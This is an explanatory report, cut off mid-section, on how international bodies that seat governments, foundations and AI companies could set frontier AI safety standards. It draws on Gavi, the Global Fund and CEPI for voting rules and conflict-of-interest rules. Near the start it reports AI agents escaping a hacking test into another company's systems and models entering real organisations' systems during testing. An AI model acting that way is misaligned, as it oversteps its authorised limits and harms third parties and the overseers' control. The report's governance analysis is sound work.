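# International bodies with public, philanthropic and industry seats that set safety standards for frontier AI

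## What these bodies are and how their parts work

An international standards body for frontier AI would write shared safety rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In a multistakeholder body, governments share formal decision-making roles with non-state groups such as companies, foundations or civil society, and a permanent staff, called the secretariat, does the daily work. As of December 2026, no organisation appears to seat governments, foundations and AI companies together to set standards for frontier AI. Organisations that finance vaccines, harmonise drug rules, write accounting standards and manage internet addresses have more experience of mixed membership, and have tried various ways of sharing power between public and private members.

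Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but each proposal defines them differently. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, uses the term for "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities", so someone must decide what counts as dangerous. European Union law presumes that a model belongs in the most heavily regulated tier once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the EU's detailed safety rules, the independent experts who drafted the rules assumed that this tier would cover 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

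A standard specifies in writing what a developer should do or how a tester should examine a system. It is binding only if a law, contract or membership rule makes it so.

The question became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke out of a hacking test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at a security firm says Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during similar tests. The safeguards in place were mostly voluntary, and later promises are not firm either. CNA's *US administration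 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under an accord with the White House, six companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Governments have also issued calls such as the Paris call for AI safety and security, though how that one will be enforced is still unclear, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

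### What a standard contains: the example of cyberattacks

A rule might require a developer to test each new model, before release, for how much it helps people carry out cyberattacks. The rule needs a threshold, a test method and a stated consequence for failing.

The companies partly agree on the thresholds at which a model's cyber capabilities become dangerous. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, compares the safety frameworks that its member companies have published. Most contain some version of two thresholds: the model significantly helps people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, or it carries out a whole attack without human help. The details differ considerably. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker with an undergraduate's grasp of offensive techniques, while one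 of Meta's concerns an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network. Several frameworks define their thresholds using the word "significant" or a near synonym. The Forum concedes that each developer must therefore judge for itself how much help is too much, which makes companies hard to compare.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a simulation in which some novices have access to the model and others do not, and testers measure how much access raises the success rate. The Forum's example is biological, but the design also works for hacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 of 40 novices get into a practice network unaided and 14 of another 40 get in with the model's help. The success rate rises from 10 to 35 per cent, an uplift of 25 percentage points. The model fails if the limit is 20 points, but if the limit is "significant" help,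 the developer can call the same result a pass. With groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift runs from roughly 8 to 42 points, so a standard has to fix the group size and state whether uncertainty counts for or against the developer.

The Safety and Security Chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most concrete text of this kind so far. It requires every developer in its scope to assess four risks, including cyber offence. Testers must get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and work at least as skilfully as the attackers they imitate, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. They also need enough time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or a proper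 search finds nobody qualified.

After the assessment, a developer may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also send a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, before the model goes on the market. The chapter sets no limit like the 20-point one in the invented example. Each developer defines and justifies its own measurable risk tiers, so the Code standardises the procedure but largely leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

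### Writing, testing, certifying and enforcing

People often use "setting standards" to cover four jobs that need different staff and powers. Writers decide what the standard requires, testers examine a particular model against it, certifiers formally declare that the results meet it, and enforcers penalise companies that fall short or refuse to take part. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new organisations, also treats norm-setting and enforcement as separate institutional models, and it leaves open whether one organisation should combine several functions.

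In the EU, experts appointed by the Commission wrote the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, and developers and outside evaluators do the testing. There is no certification in the strict sense. The developer makes its own case in its report, and regulators then presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the law, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company may instead prove its compliance another way. The Commission handles enforcement, and from 2 August 2026 it could request information, demand access to models or order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

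The division between writing rules and certifying models matters a great deal for a board with company seats. When such a board writes a general rule, every company on it has to follow that rule. If it also certified individual models, companies would vote on whether a competitor's unreleased product may go on sale, and they would need to see confidential test results. A body that only writes rules avoids this problem but depends on others to put its rules into effect. According to a July 2026 commentary from the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, AI governance already produces plenty of principles but has too few institutions to test systems, share information and coordinate responses.

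### The parts of the organisation

The board makes the final decisions on which standards to develop and adopt, whom to hire and how to spend the money. Its members usually come from constituencies, each a group, such as donor governments or vaccine makers, that shares one or more seats and chooses who fills them. In an AI body, the large developers might form one constituency and smaller developers another, and the choice of groups would determine much of the balance of power before any vote. Independent members serve in a personal capacity and represent no constituency.

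Voting rules determine how much power each seat carries. A hypothetical board of 20 might have eight governments, four foundations, four AI companies and four independent members. If a standard needs two thirds of all votes, it must get 14. The blocking minority, the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision, is then seven, so the four companies would need three allies to block the standard. The same board could instead use voting blocs, sets of seats whose votes the chair counts separately, and require a majority in each. The company bloc would then need three of its four votes to approve a standard, so two companies could block it on their own. Under full consensus, any single member could block it. *International AI Institutions* lists the choice between consensus and majority voting among the questions that designers have yet to settle.

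Expert committees under the board draft the technical standards. Companies may have the most influence here, because the people who know how to test a frontier model often work for a company that makes one. Some designs therefore rely on independent experts with limited terms. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry of emergency plans for AI. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios and set the audit criteria.

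The secretariat prepares papers, drafts texts, runs reviews and carries out the board's decisions. Part-time board members mostly choose among options that the full-time staff present, so who becomes chief executive can matter as much as a few board votes.

Funders may or may not sit on the board. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, the main technical standard-setters for AI, have their own income from royalties on the standards they sell. But this puts most of the texts behind a paywall, which is awkward for safety rules that outsiders should be able to check.

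### One draft, from proposal to adoption

Suppose a government proposes that the body adopt the cyberattack test. The secretariat checks that the subject falls within the mandate, and the board decides whether to start work. Proposals can fail at this stage. ISO and its partner, for example, act only on proposals that their members approve, so a subject they would rather avoid may never reach a drafting committee.

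A committee then writes a first draft, deciding who counts as a novice, which practice network to use and how large an uplift is too large. The secretariat publishes the draft for comment, sorts the replies and passes them to the committee, which revises the draft and explains what it rejected. After one or more rounds, the board votes on whether to adopt the standard. An adopted standard binds companies only when a law, a contract or their own membership terms refer to it.

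The EU's Code was developed in a similar way, but without a multistakeholder board to approve it. Three working groups drafted its safety rules, covering risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, subject to assessment by the Commission and the member states, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Independent chairs led the drafting, and companies and civil society groups commented on the drafts. Public authorities decided on approval without a company vote, whereas a body with company seats would give companies a vote at that stage.

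The EU safety chapter took nine months, which is quick for the field. ISO and its partner typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee can start sooner. The chapter's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Even two years may be too long for a cyberattack test, since attackers and defenders both change their methods, and a practice network that stops novices this year may not be a fair test of the next generation of models.

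### Why the body needs the companies it regulates

The companies have most of what such a body needs. They have money, employ many of the people who can design the tests, and control access to unreleased models, including the versions without safeguards that a good test requires. The EU chapter's drafters asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit alone. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which attracted experts from the leading developers partly by paying far more than government usually does.

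The same companies gain from weak rules. Mengesha argues that a developer that slows down or adds safeguards bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, so firms invest too little in such protections. He adds that vague commitments preserve a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A cyber threshold that leaves "significant" undefined gives a company this advantage, whatever the reason for the wording.

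Strict rules can also benefit a company if they hurt its rivals more. A large developer can pay for outside evaluators, specialist staff and a month of testing with a small share of its budget, while a start-up facing the same requirements may miss its launch date. The EU Code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies for this reason. A board that watched only for companies seeking weak standards would miss a large company arguing for an expensive one.

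Companies may still support some strict and fair rules. Mengesha cites laboratory games in which players jointly pay to avert a disaster. When nobody knows where the danger point lies, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. If AI developers behave similarly, each has something to gain from a clear threshold that also binds its competitors. The evidence comes from climate experiments, so it suggests only that developers might support such a threshold.

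Governments bring legal force, a claim to act for the public and, in several countries, safety institutes with technical staff who do not work for a developer. They also want to protect national companies, keep military uses hidden and deny advantages to rival states. These interests can undermine standards work, as at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Critics have accused it of letting through low-quality or politically motivated proposals, and several important participants, including some major US companies, left. Wider membership does not solve the problem by itself. The policy brief on safety institutes rates a small group of like-minded states high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a globally inclusive process the reverse.

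Foundations can provide money that does not depend on AI sales or a government's annual budget. They can pay for independent evaluators, or for the travel and technical advice that poorer countries need to use their seats. But foundations also have their own interests. A foundation answers to its trustees, who may hold firm views about which AI risks matter most, and its endowment may include shares in technology companies. It may also fund the experts and civil society groups that hold other seats on the same board, in which case several members who appear independent share a funder.

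A conflict of interest arises when a secondary interest, such as shares or an employer, could sway a person's judgement on the body's main purpose. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the person leaves the discussion or the vote. Capture is a gradual, lasting shift of the rule-making body towards the interests of those it is meant to regulate, and it can happen without any single improper vote. The risk of capture is clearest in a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under a public regulator. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the three companies are exploring one, and *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) describes the plan as going ahead without government oversight.

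Recusal works well when conflicts are occasional, as when a board member's former employer bids for a contract. On a board that writes rules for frontier AI, the developers' representatives have a stake in nearly every standard. Requiring them all to leave the room each time would make their seats of little use to them, but letting them all stay would mean the recusal rule applied to almost none of the important decisions.

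## Gavi: vaccine makers and a foundation on the board

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, pays for vaccines in lower-income countries. A government asks for money to add a vaccine to its routine programme, independent experts judge whether the country can manage it, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, usually buys the doses in bulk. Gavi says it has helped to immunise over 1.2 billion children since 2000, according to a press release published by allAfrica. Companies that sell these vaccines sit on Gavi's board beside the governments and the foundation that pay for them. An AI standards body would have a similar mix of members, and some proposals for one cite Gavi as a model.

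Gavi does not write safety standards. UNICEF buys only vaccines that meet the quality standards of the World Health Organization (WHO) (Klabbers 2025, *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*). A vaccine maker on Gavi's board therefore votes on spending and strategy, while a different organisation judges its product. An AI board would vote on the safety rules themselves, so Gavi's experience is more useful for handling money and conflicts of interest than for writing rules.

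### Who holds the seats

Gavi lists 27 voting seats on its board, 18 for representatives and nine for independent members, plus a non-voting seat for the chief executive. The two committees that matter most for conflicts of interest are the Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee, which makes commercially sensitive decisions, and the Governance Committee, which oversees appointments and the conflict rules.

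| Group | Votes on the board | Seats on the Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee | Seats on the Governance Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Implementing governments, whose countries receive support | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gates Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vaccine makers from industrialised countries | 1 | 0 | 1, shared with developing-country makers |
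| Vaccine makers from developing countries | 1 | 0 | Shared, as above |
| Civil society organisations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Research and technical institutes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent members | 9 | None reserved | 2 |
| Board and committee chairs, by office | None extra | 4 | 1, without a vote |
| Chief executive | 0 | 1, without a vote | 1, without a vote |

Under Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), the Governance Committee can object to a constituency's choice of representative only if the person fails the minimum criteria or the constituency broke its own selection rules. Three quarters of the other board members can remove someone for serious misconduct, but the constituency then names the successor. Governments and foundations therefore have little say over which company represents the industry. In July 2026, the member and alternate for the industrialised-country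 makers were both Pfizer executives, according to Gavi's *Declarations of Interest* (2026). The developing-country makers had an alternate from Bio Farma of Indonesia but no full member listed, although Gavi (2026) records a June recommendation to appoint Mahima Datla.

Two votes out of 27 are too few to pass or block an ordinary decision at a meeting. A single member has more power between meetings, because the board can decide in writing only if every voting member agrees, so one refusal forces a meeting. The board approves most appointments without discussion, but one objection prevents this too. Gavi has no separate voting blocs like those at the Global Fund, a similar health fund.

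The nine independent members outnumber the companies and the Gates Foundation combined by three to one. Gavi describes them as people with no professional association with its work, though some have ties to the field. In the 2026 declarations, one listed a place on the scientific committee of a vaccine trial and another listed a stepdaughter's link to Pfizer UK, neither of which is improper.

### From UNICEF to a Swiss foundation

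Vaccine makers helped plan Gavi. At a World Bank summit in March 1998, company heads, foundations and international agencies discussed why immunisation had stalled in the poorest countries. A representative of the drug makers' federation asked why companies should invest hundreds of millions of dollars in a new vaccine when nobody was buying existing ones for those countries. The Gates Foundation then indicated that it might give $750 million. The first formal board met in October 1999, with industry represented, and the foundation signed the grant a month later.

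For its first decade the alliance was an unincorporated partnership. UNICEF hosted its small secretariat and employed the secretariat's staff. A separate American charity, with its own staff and board, held the money. The charity's board members served in a personal capacity and decided what to fund. The alliance's main board set strategy, so its decisions had no direct financial effect on the members. Klabbers reports that conflicts of interest on the main board were relatively rare.

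In 2009 Gavi merged the two boards into one, which governs a Swiss foundation. The foundation became the secretariat's employer, and Switzerland granted it privileges and immunities like those of an international organisation. Gavi's *Consent Agenda* (2020) explains that the Swiss authority supervising foundations must approve any change to the statutes. The merger made the secretariat independent of UNICEF, but it also gave companies, governments and UN agencies votes on money that some of them might receive. A new AI body could have two boards, as Gavi once did, with one for strategy and another, without company members, for grants and contracts.

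The board selects the chief executive for renewable four-year terms, and the chief executive hires the staff. Within board-approved budgets, senior officers can sign agreements with countries and suppliers, pay out programme money and set internal staff policies. They need board approval for agreements on capital items over $1 million. The secretariat also influences what reaches the board, because the Board Secretary helps prepare the agenda and the secretariat nominates the pool of experts who review countries' applications.

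Gavi's *Annex B* (2024) proposed a First Response Fund for health emergencies. An internal committee under the chief executive could approve withdrawals of less than $50 million, and the secretariat would only have to notify the finance committee and the fund's donors. Larger withdrawals would go to the board after the donors had 72 hours to comment. An AI body would also need to define when staff may act alone if it had to issue an urgent safety rule between board meetings.

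### How the conflict-of-interest rules work

The 2009 merger made these rules much more important, and Gavi applied them strictly at first. Before a 2011 board discussion on whether to fund vaccines against additional diseases, the chair's side asked the manufacturers' delegations to leave the room. The companies thought this was too harsh, arguing that they could have explained production times and that other members, such as countries hoping for the vaccines, also had an interest in the result. Gavi later let them stay, make a statement and answer questions, but not vote.

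Gavi's *Conflicts of Interest Policy for Governance Bodies* (2020) requires members to declare their own interests and those of close family when they join, at the start of each year and whenever a new interest arises. Interests can be personal, financial or organisational, such as a job at a company that may benefit from a vote. The secretariat keeps a register and puts the relevant declarations before each meeting.

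The annual form goes to the Board Secretary. The Board Chair normally decides how to handle a conflict, but at a meeting the person chairing it decides, with help from the Board Secretary and the legal director if needed. If that person has the conflict, the Board Chair takes over, and if the Board Chair has it, the Vice Chair does. Members can appeal to the Governance Committee. While a case is under review, the member must stay out of the discussion and not try to influence others.

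Gavi's *Guidance and Procedure Conflicts of Interest Policy for Governance Bodies* gives worked examples. If the board is about to approve a grant to a member's organisation:

1. The chair announces the conflict, or the member does if the chair has missed it.
2. Staff present the proposal to everyone.
3. The conflicted member may make one statement, which is the last chance to comment.
4. The others discuss the proposal while the conflicted member stays in the room but says nothing.
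5. The chair may ask the member to leave for the vote, and the minutes record the abstention.

The rules are stricter for competitive contracts. A member with relevant business ties to a bidder must withdraw from the discussion and the vote, though the chair may first invite a statement. Someone who moves between two organisations with board seats counts as having an interest in the former employer for 12 months. The 12-month rule would be useful on an AI board, where people might move between a developer, a safety institute and a foundation.

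If only the main representative has a conflict, the alternate can vote instead. This does not work when both come from the same company, as in July 2026, when both were Pfizer executives. Any decision that affected Pfizer would leave the industrialised-country makers with no representative free of a conflict. An AI body could avoid this problem by requiring the member and the alternate to come from different developers.

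Under an exemption, representatives of implementing governments may vote on general policies that benefit them all, and must step aside only when a decision concerns programmes in their own country. The same exemption for AI developers would let them vote on almost every general standard. Gavi is stricter with vaccine makers and does not let a company vote on a decision that may bring it money.

Gavi's *Consent Agenda* (2018) reports that, during a review of the policy, members asked why a conflicted member could stay in the room and whether chairs had too much discretion. They were told that varied interests are an asset to the alliance and that chairs have written guidance and legal advice. An earlier draft would have ignored financial interests below 2 per cent of a company, but members objected that the share was hard to measure. The final version required disclosure of every financial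 interest except investments controlled by an independent manager.

Gavi's rules on sanctions are less developed than its rules on disclosure. A serious breach can lead to removal, but members are encouraged, not required, to report colleagues they suspect of hiding an interest. According to Gavi's *Governance Committee Chair report* (2025), the committee was still discussing rule changes that would let it enforce ethics policies, including by removing officials, and acknowledged that enforcement was complex.

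### Decisions that the companies do not see

Gavi excludes companies from commercially sensitive matters. Manufacturers had a seat on the board's Executive Committee from 2008 but chose not to seek reappointment in 2012, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI "strengthens governance structure"* (2012). The board's chair said their departure would simplify the committee's decisions.

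Gavi's *Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee Charter* (2023) lets the committee approve sensitive purchasing decisions by a simple majority, without returning to the full board. No vaccine maker has a seat on the committee. Only members may attend, so a company on the main board cannot learn the buyer's plans by sitting in as an observer, and members may not pass on the papers or minutes. But these rules also make the committee's decisions hard for anyone else to check.

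An AI body would need similar protection for unreleased models and details of security weaknesses. Gavi gives conflicted members no seats on the relevant committee, which is simpler than deciding on recusal item by item. But the industry still has a vote on the Governance Committee, which drafts the conflict policy and hears appeals under it. An AI body could leave industry off its equivalent committee without losing any technical knowledge.

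### The pneumococcal commitment

The hardest test of Gavi's relationship with industry was the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia. In such a commitment, donors promise to subsidise future purchases of a product that meets certain requirements, to give companies a reason to develop it and build enough factories. Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation together committed $1.5 billion, and the scheme started in 2009.

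According to Klabbers, suppliers signed ten-year contracts and agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose. They also received a top-up of $3.50 a dose on roughly the first 20 per cent of their doses. A company contracted to supply 100 million doses at the maximum price would therefore get $7 for each of the first 20 million and $3.50 for each of the other 80 million. Its total income would be $420 million, including $70 million in subsidy, or an average of $4.20 a dose. If all $1.5 billion went on top-ups, it would cover about 430 million doses.

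The first two suppliers were Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, large companies that already sold, or were about to sell, pneumococcal vaccines in rich countries. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objected that the subsidy mostly benefited these two firms and that the vaccine remained too expensive for countries that would later lose Gavi's support. Gavi argued that the scheme secured supplies and brought the vaccine to poor countries earlier than they would otherwise have got it.

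The two vaccines had regulatory approval or were close to it when the scheme began, so the subsidy probably had little to do with their invention. It could still have persuaded the companies to build more capacity and supply poor countries sooner. Evaluators cannot observe what Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline would have done without the money, so it is difficult to say how much of the $1.5 billion was necessary. Klabbers calls the legal and governance structure relatively cumbersome but still considers the scheme an excellent template for public–private work.

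Gavi's later purchases suggest that tougher bargaining could lower prices. In its first ten years it relied mostly on bulk demand, which reduced prices less than its supporters had hoped. Even the vaccine industry told Gavi it could have done more. Gavi then offered manufacturers longer contracts, early payment and guaranteed volumes. In April 2012, agreements with two makers of rotavirus vaccine cut the price by two thirds. A year later an Indian company offered a five-in-one childhood vaccine at $1.19 a dose, compared with an average of $2.17 the year before. The new contracts explain these lower prices more directly than the governance changes made around the same time, when companies left the Executive Committee and lost their vote on funding decisions that affected them.

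The commitment also limited each participant's power by dividing the work. WHO assessed the vaccines, UNICEF signed the supply contracts and the World Bank held the donors' money. A company that wanted easier terms would have had to persuade several institutions. An AI body could likewise leave model testing to national safety institutes.

### How much influence does the Gates Foundation have?

The Gates Foundation has one of the 27 votes on Gavi's board, but much more influence than that suggests. Its first $750 million made Gavi possible, and by June 2022 it had committed $4.1 billion in total. In 2025 it pledged another $1.6 billion over five years, according to ContagionLive's *Gates Foundation Pledges $1.6 Billion to Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2025). All other private donors together have provided only about 2 per cent of Gavi's resources, before matching contributions. If the foundation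 threatened to leave, the board would therefore have to take it seriously, even if the foundation never mentioned its money at a meeting.

The foundation's position is also unusually secure. Gavi's *Statuts*, the French text of its founding rules, reserves a seat for it by name, while at the Global Fund private foundations share a seat and choose who fills it. The Gavi board's Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee and Governance Committee each reserve a place for the foundation too. When Gavi reviewed its conflict policy in 2017 and 2018, the foundation sent comments in both rounds. The board paper mentions first-round comments from only two other members, Canada and the Netherlands. Any constituency could have taken part, but the foundation has staff with the time to do so.

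The foundation also works with vaccine suppliers. Before the Indian manufacturer offered its $1.19 vaccine, the foundation had paid for technical support that helped the company enter the market. This brought in a competitor and probably helped to lower the price, but it also meant that a voting member of the buyer's board had supported one of the sellers. Gavi's policy defines an organisational interest broadly, and the definition arguably covers this kind of funding agreement. A foundation on an AI board could face the same question if it funded a testing company whose methods the board wanted to adopt.

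Critics say that the foundation steers global health towards technological solutions and a business-like approach. Gavi's focus on new vaccines and measurable results fits this description fairly well. Klabbers answers that a board seat at least makes the foundation's views visible and lets governments argue with them. The foundation's money for Gavi goes into a common pool that all the members govern, whereas its separate grants to WHO risk bypassing WHO's own decision-making.

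This is a good argument for giving a major funder a seat instead of letting it influence the organisation from outside, but it does not show that the funder's influence is small. The votes don't show how often other members dropped a proposal because they expected the foundation to dislike it. An AI body that depended on one philanthropic donor would have the same problem, and limiting any single funder's share of the budget would address it more directly than taking away the donor's vote.

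### The loss of American money

The United States, for decades one of Gavi's major backers, announced in 2025 that it would stop funding the alliance. An American official, Mark Kevin Lloyd, had joined the board that year in one of the five donor seats, but Gavi later removed him from its list of members. A spokesperson told Devex's *Scoop* that donor governments divide their seats among themselves according to each country's financial commitments, and that the United States had not yet pledged. The July 2026 board list still has no American member or alternate in the donor seats.

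Gavi was already planning to reduce some spending before the announcement. In June 2024 its board approved an estimate of $850 million for support to partner organisations, down from about $1 billion (Gavi, 2025). The cut falls on global and regional work, while country-level funding stays the same. Gavi (2025), which dates from July, allows for further changes if the board revises its priorities for 2026 to 2030, and reports that some partners doubted whether the new fund for their work would be large enough. WHO and UNICEF receive some of this money and vote on the board, so UN agencies as well as companies have conflicts of interest.

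The donors' rule gives governments a reason to pay and stops a country from keeping a donor seat after it withdraws its money. The same rule could harm an AI standards body. Many of the leading developers are American, so a board that dropped the United States for not paying would lose the government with the most legal power over those developers.

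## The Global Fund and CEPI: limiting the votes of donors and companies

Companies hold two of the 27 votes on Gavi's board, which are all counted together. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria divides its board's votes into two groups, and a motion must pass in both. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds research on vaccines against epidemic diseases, removed company representatives from its board and gave most of the votes to independent members. Neither arrangement lets a company veto a decision. Yet when only one vaccine company executive had a vote, CEPI weakened a policy that vaccine makers disliked.

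### Two groups of ten votes

The Global Fund is a Swiss foundation that collects money from donors and grants it to programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Under its bylaws (Global Fund, 2022), the board has 20 voting members in two groups of ten. The names in the table come from *Constituencies*, the Fund's list of the groups that share seats.

| | Donor group | Implementer group |
|---|---|---|
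| Governments | 8 votes: United States; United Kingdom; France; Germany; Japan; Canada, Switzerland and Australia; the European Commission with Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain; Point Seven, a group of smaller European donors | 7 votes: Eastern and Southern Africa; West and Central Africa; Eastern Europe and Central Asia; Eastern Mediterranean; Latin America and Caribbean; South East Asia; Western Pacific |
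| Non-state members | 2 votes: private sector; private foundations | 3 votes: NGOs from developed countries; NGOs from developing countries; communities living with the diseases |

The board tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, any voting member can call a vote, and the motion needs two thirds of the members present in each group. When all ten members of a group attend, the motion needs seven of their votes, so four members can block it. The board can meet with only six members of a group, and then three can block a motion because it needs four votes. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the rule counts everyone present.

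If a motion needed two-thirds of all 20 votes, seven opponents could block it. Under the two-group rule, four opponents can block a motion that has the other 16 votes, provided all four belong to the same group. Neither the donors nor the countries that receive the money can therefore outvote the other.

Companies and foundations get much less protection. Each has one vote in the donor group, so at full attendance they would need two donor governments to join them to block a motion. The eight donor governments can carry the group without either if they all agree. In the other group, the seven implementing governments have exactly the seven votes they need, so the NGOs and affected communities can block a motion only if a government joins them. Together, the governments in both groups could pass a motion that every non-state member opposed.

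The board can also approve a motion without a vote unless enough members object. Four objections from one group stop an ordinary motion, but a motion to refuse funding goes through unless four members of each group object. This procedure therefore makes it easier to refuse money than to grant it. For example, four donors can stop a motion to grant money on their own, but four implementing governments cannot rescue a rejected application unless four members of the donor group also object.

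The United Nations' AIDS programme, WHO and the trustee of the fund's money attend the board without a vote, whereas the UN agencies on Gavi's board can vote. The chair and vice-chair, whose posts alternate between the two groups every three years, have no vote either. They can take urgent decisions together between meetings. If they disagree, the chair decides, but the board must receive an immediate explanation of why the matter could not wait.

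Choosing the chief executive also requires support from both groups. Board members rank the candidates in several rounds and eliminate the weakest each time. According to a Global Fund board paper, the remaining candidate then needs the votes of two thirds of each group, and the procedure worked well in 2017. Four members of either group can therefore reject a candidate whom everyone else supports.

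As at Gavi, donor governments divide their seats among themselves. In 2017 the board created a non-voting seat for public donors that had each pledged at least $10 million but did not belong to an existing donor constituency (Global Fund, *Donor Group revised process for public donor seat allocation*, 2018). This lets new donors join board discussions without changing the balance of votes between the groups.

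Unlike Gavi, the Global Fund has no independent voting members on its board. *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board*, by Rivers, examined whether it should have some and whether the voting blocs still made sense. Rivers founded Aidspan, which monitors the fund, and interviewed more than two dozen past and present officials and board delegates. A representative must both answer to a constituency and act in the fund's best interests. The bylaws include both duties, but members have to work out how to reconcile them.

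### Separating review, management and inspection

The Global Fund's secretariat receives grant applications and sends them to the Technical Review Panel, a team of outside experts appointed by the board. The panel makes a recommendation on each proposal, and the board decides whether to commit the money. The secretariat then negotiates and signs the agreement and manages the grant. The World Bank holds most of the donors' contributions in a trust account.

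The Global Fund's Office of the Inspector General audits the fund's work and investigates misuse. The Inspector General reports to the board through the Audit and Finance Committee, not to the chief executive, so the executive who manages the grants cannot keep a critical report from the board. A separate panel of evaluators checks the quality and independence of studies on whether the fund's spending works.

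The separation is limited because the secretariat commissions the Technical Review Panel and coordinates the search for its members, but must also protect the panel's independence. A chief executive who wanted a more lenient panel could try to influence the shortlist, although the board makes the appointments. An AI standards body would face a similar risk if its secretariat chose the outside experts who were supposed to criticise its drafts.

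### The crisis of 2011 and 2012

These arrangements came under severe pressure in 2011, when Germany and several other donors suspended payments. The inspector general had found that recipients in several countries, including Mali, Mauritania, Djibouti and Zambia, had misused grants or could not account for the money. Press reports in January 2011 put the total at about $34 million. This was a small fraction of the more than $10 billion the fund had paid out, but the inspectors had examined only part of the spending.

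The inspector found and reported the misuse, as intended. But the review panel could not have prevented most of it, because it judged plans before any money was paid out and so could not catch forged receipts or claims for training courses that never took place. That task fell to the secretariat, which managed the grants and had spent years trying to get money to patients quickly.

Defenders of the fund pointed out that it published its inspector's findings when many aid agencies did not. An organisation that investigates fraud thoroughly and publishes the results can appear more corrupt than one that barely investigates. The donors' reaction therefore gave the fund a reason to prefer a less thorough inspector.

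The Global Fund's board asked an outside panel to review the fund's controls. Michael Leavitt, a former American health secretary, and Festus Mogae, a former president of Botswana, led the panel, which reported in September 2011. It called for an explicit policy on risk, stronger governance and a new process for approving grants. In November the board cancelled a planned funding round because the fund lacked the money, and adopted a reform plan. Michel Kazatchkine, the executive director, announced his resignation in January 2012. Gabriel Jaramillo, a former banker, took over as general manager and moved more staff into managing grants.

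The reforms also changed how countries applied for money. Previously they had submitted proposals in competitive rounds, often without knowing how much they could expect. The board replaced the rounds with a model that gave countries an indicative amount and let them develop proposals with the secretariat before the final review. This shifted the argument to how to divide the money. Devex's *On the agenda* reported that the Stop TB Partnership, a group campaigning against tuberculosis, wanted other allocation methods and more money for the disease. The Global Fund provided more than 80 per cent of outside funding for tuberculosis programmes, so a small change in the allocation formula could matter a great deal to patients.

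In November 2012 the Global Fund's board dismissed the inspector general, John Parsons, saying that his performance was unsatisfactory. His independence had protected him from the secretariat but not from the board, some of whose members represented governments whose programmes he audited. The dismissal shows why an inspector needs a fixed term and published grounds for removal as well as direct access to the board, although it does not prove that those members punished him for his findings.

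The board took longer to reform itself. The Global Fund's *Enhanced Governance Structure and Revised Core Documents* set out a new committee structure, which the board approved in January 2016 along with revised bylaws. One of the three standing committees now oversees ethics and governance. The voting rule still uses the two groups, which suggests that members saw poor management as a bigger problem than the division of votes.

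### CEPI: from company representatives to independent members

CEPI was a response to the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, when possible vaccines existed but nobody had tested them enough to use them early. Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust (a large British medical charity) and the World Economic Forum set it up. It funds vaccines that companies have little commercial reason to develop, so it depends on those companies for factories and expertise.

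In its concept note, CEPI (2016) listed 17 members of its interim board, including officials from governments, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. Four were executives of the vaccine makers GlaxoSmithKline, Merck, PaxVax and the Serum Institute of India. The chief executive of PaxVax joined as the delegate of a biotechnology trade association, according to a PaxVax (2016) press release.

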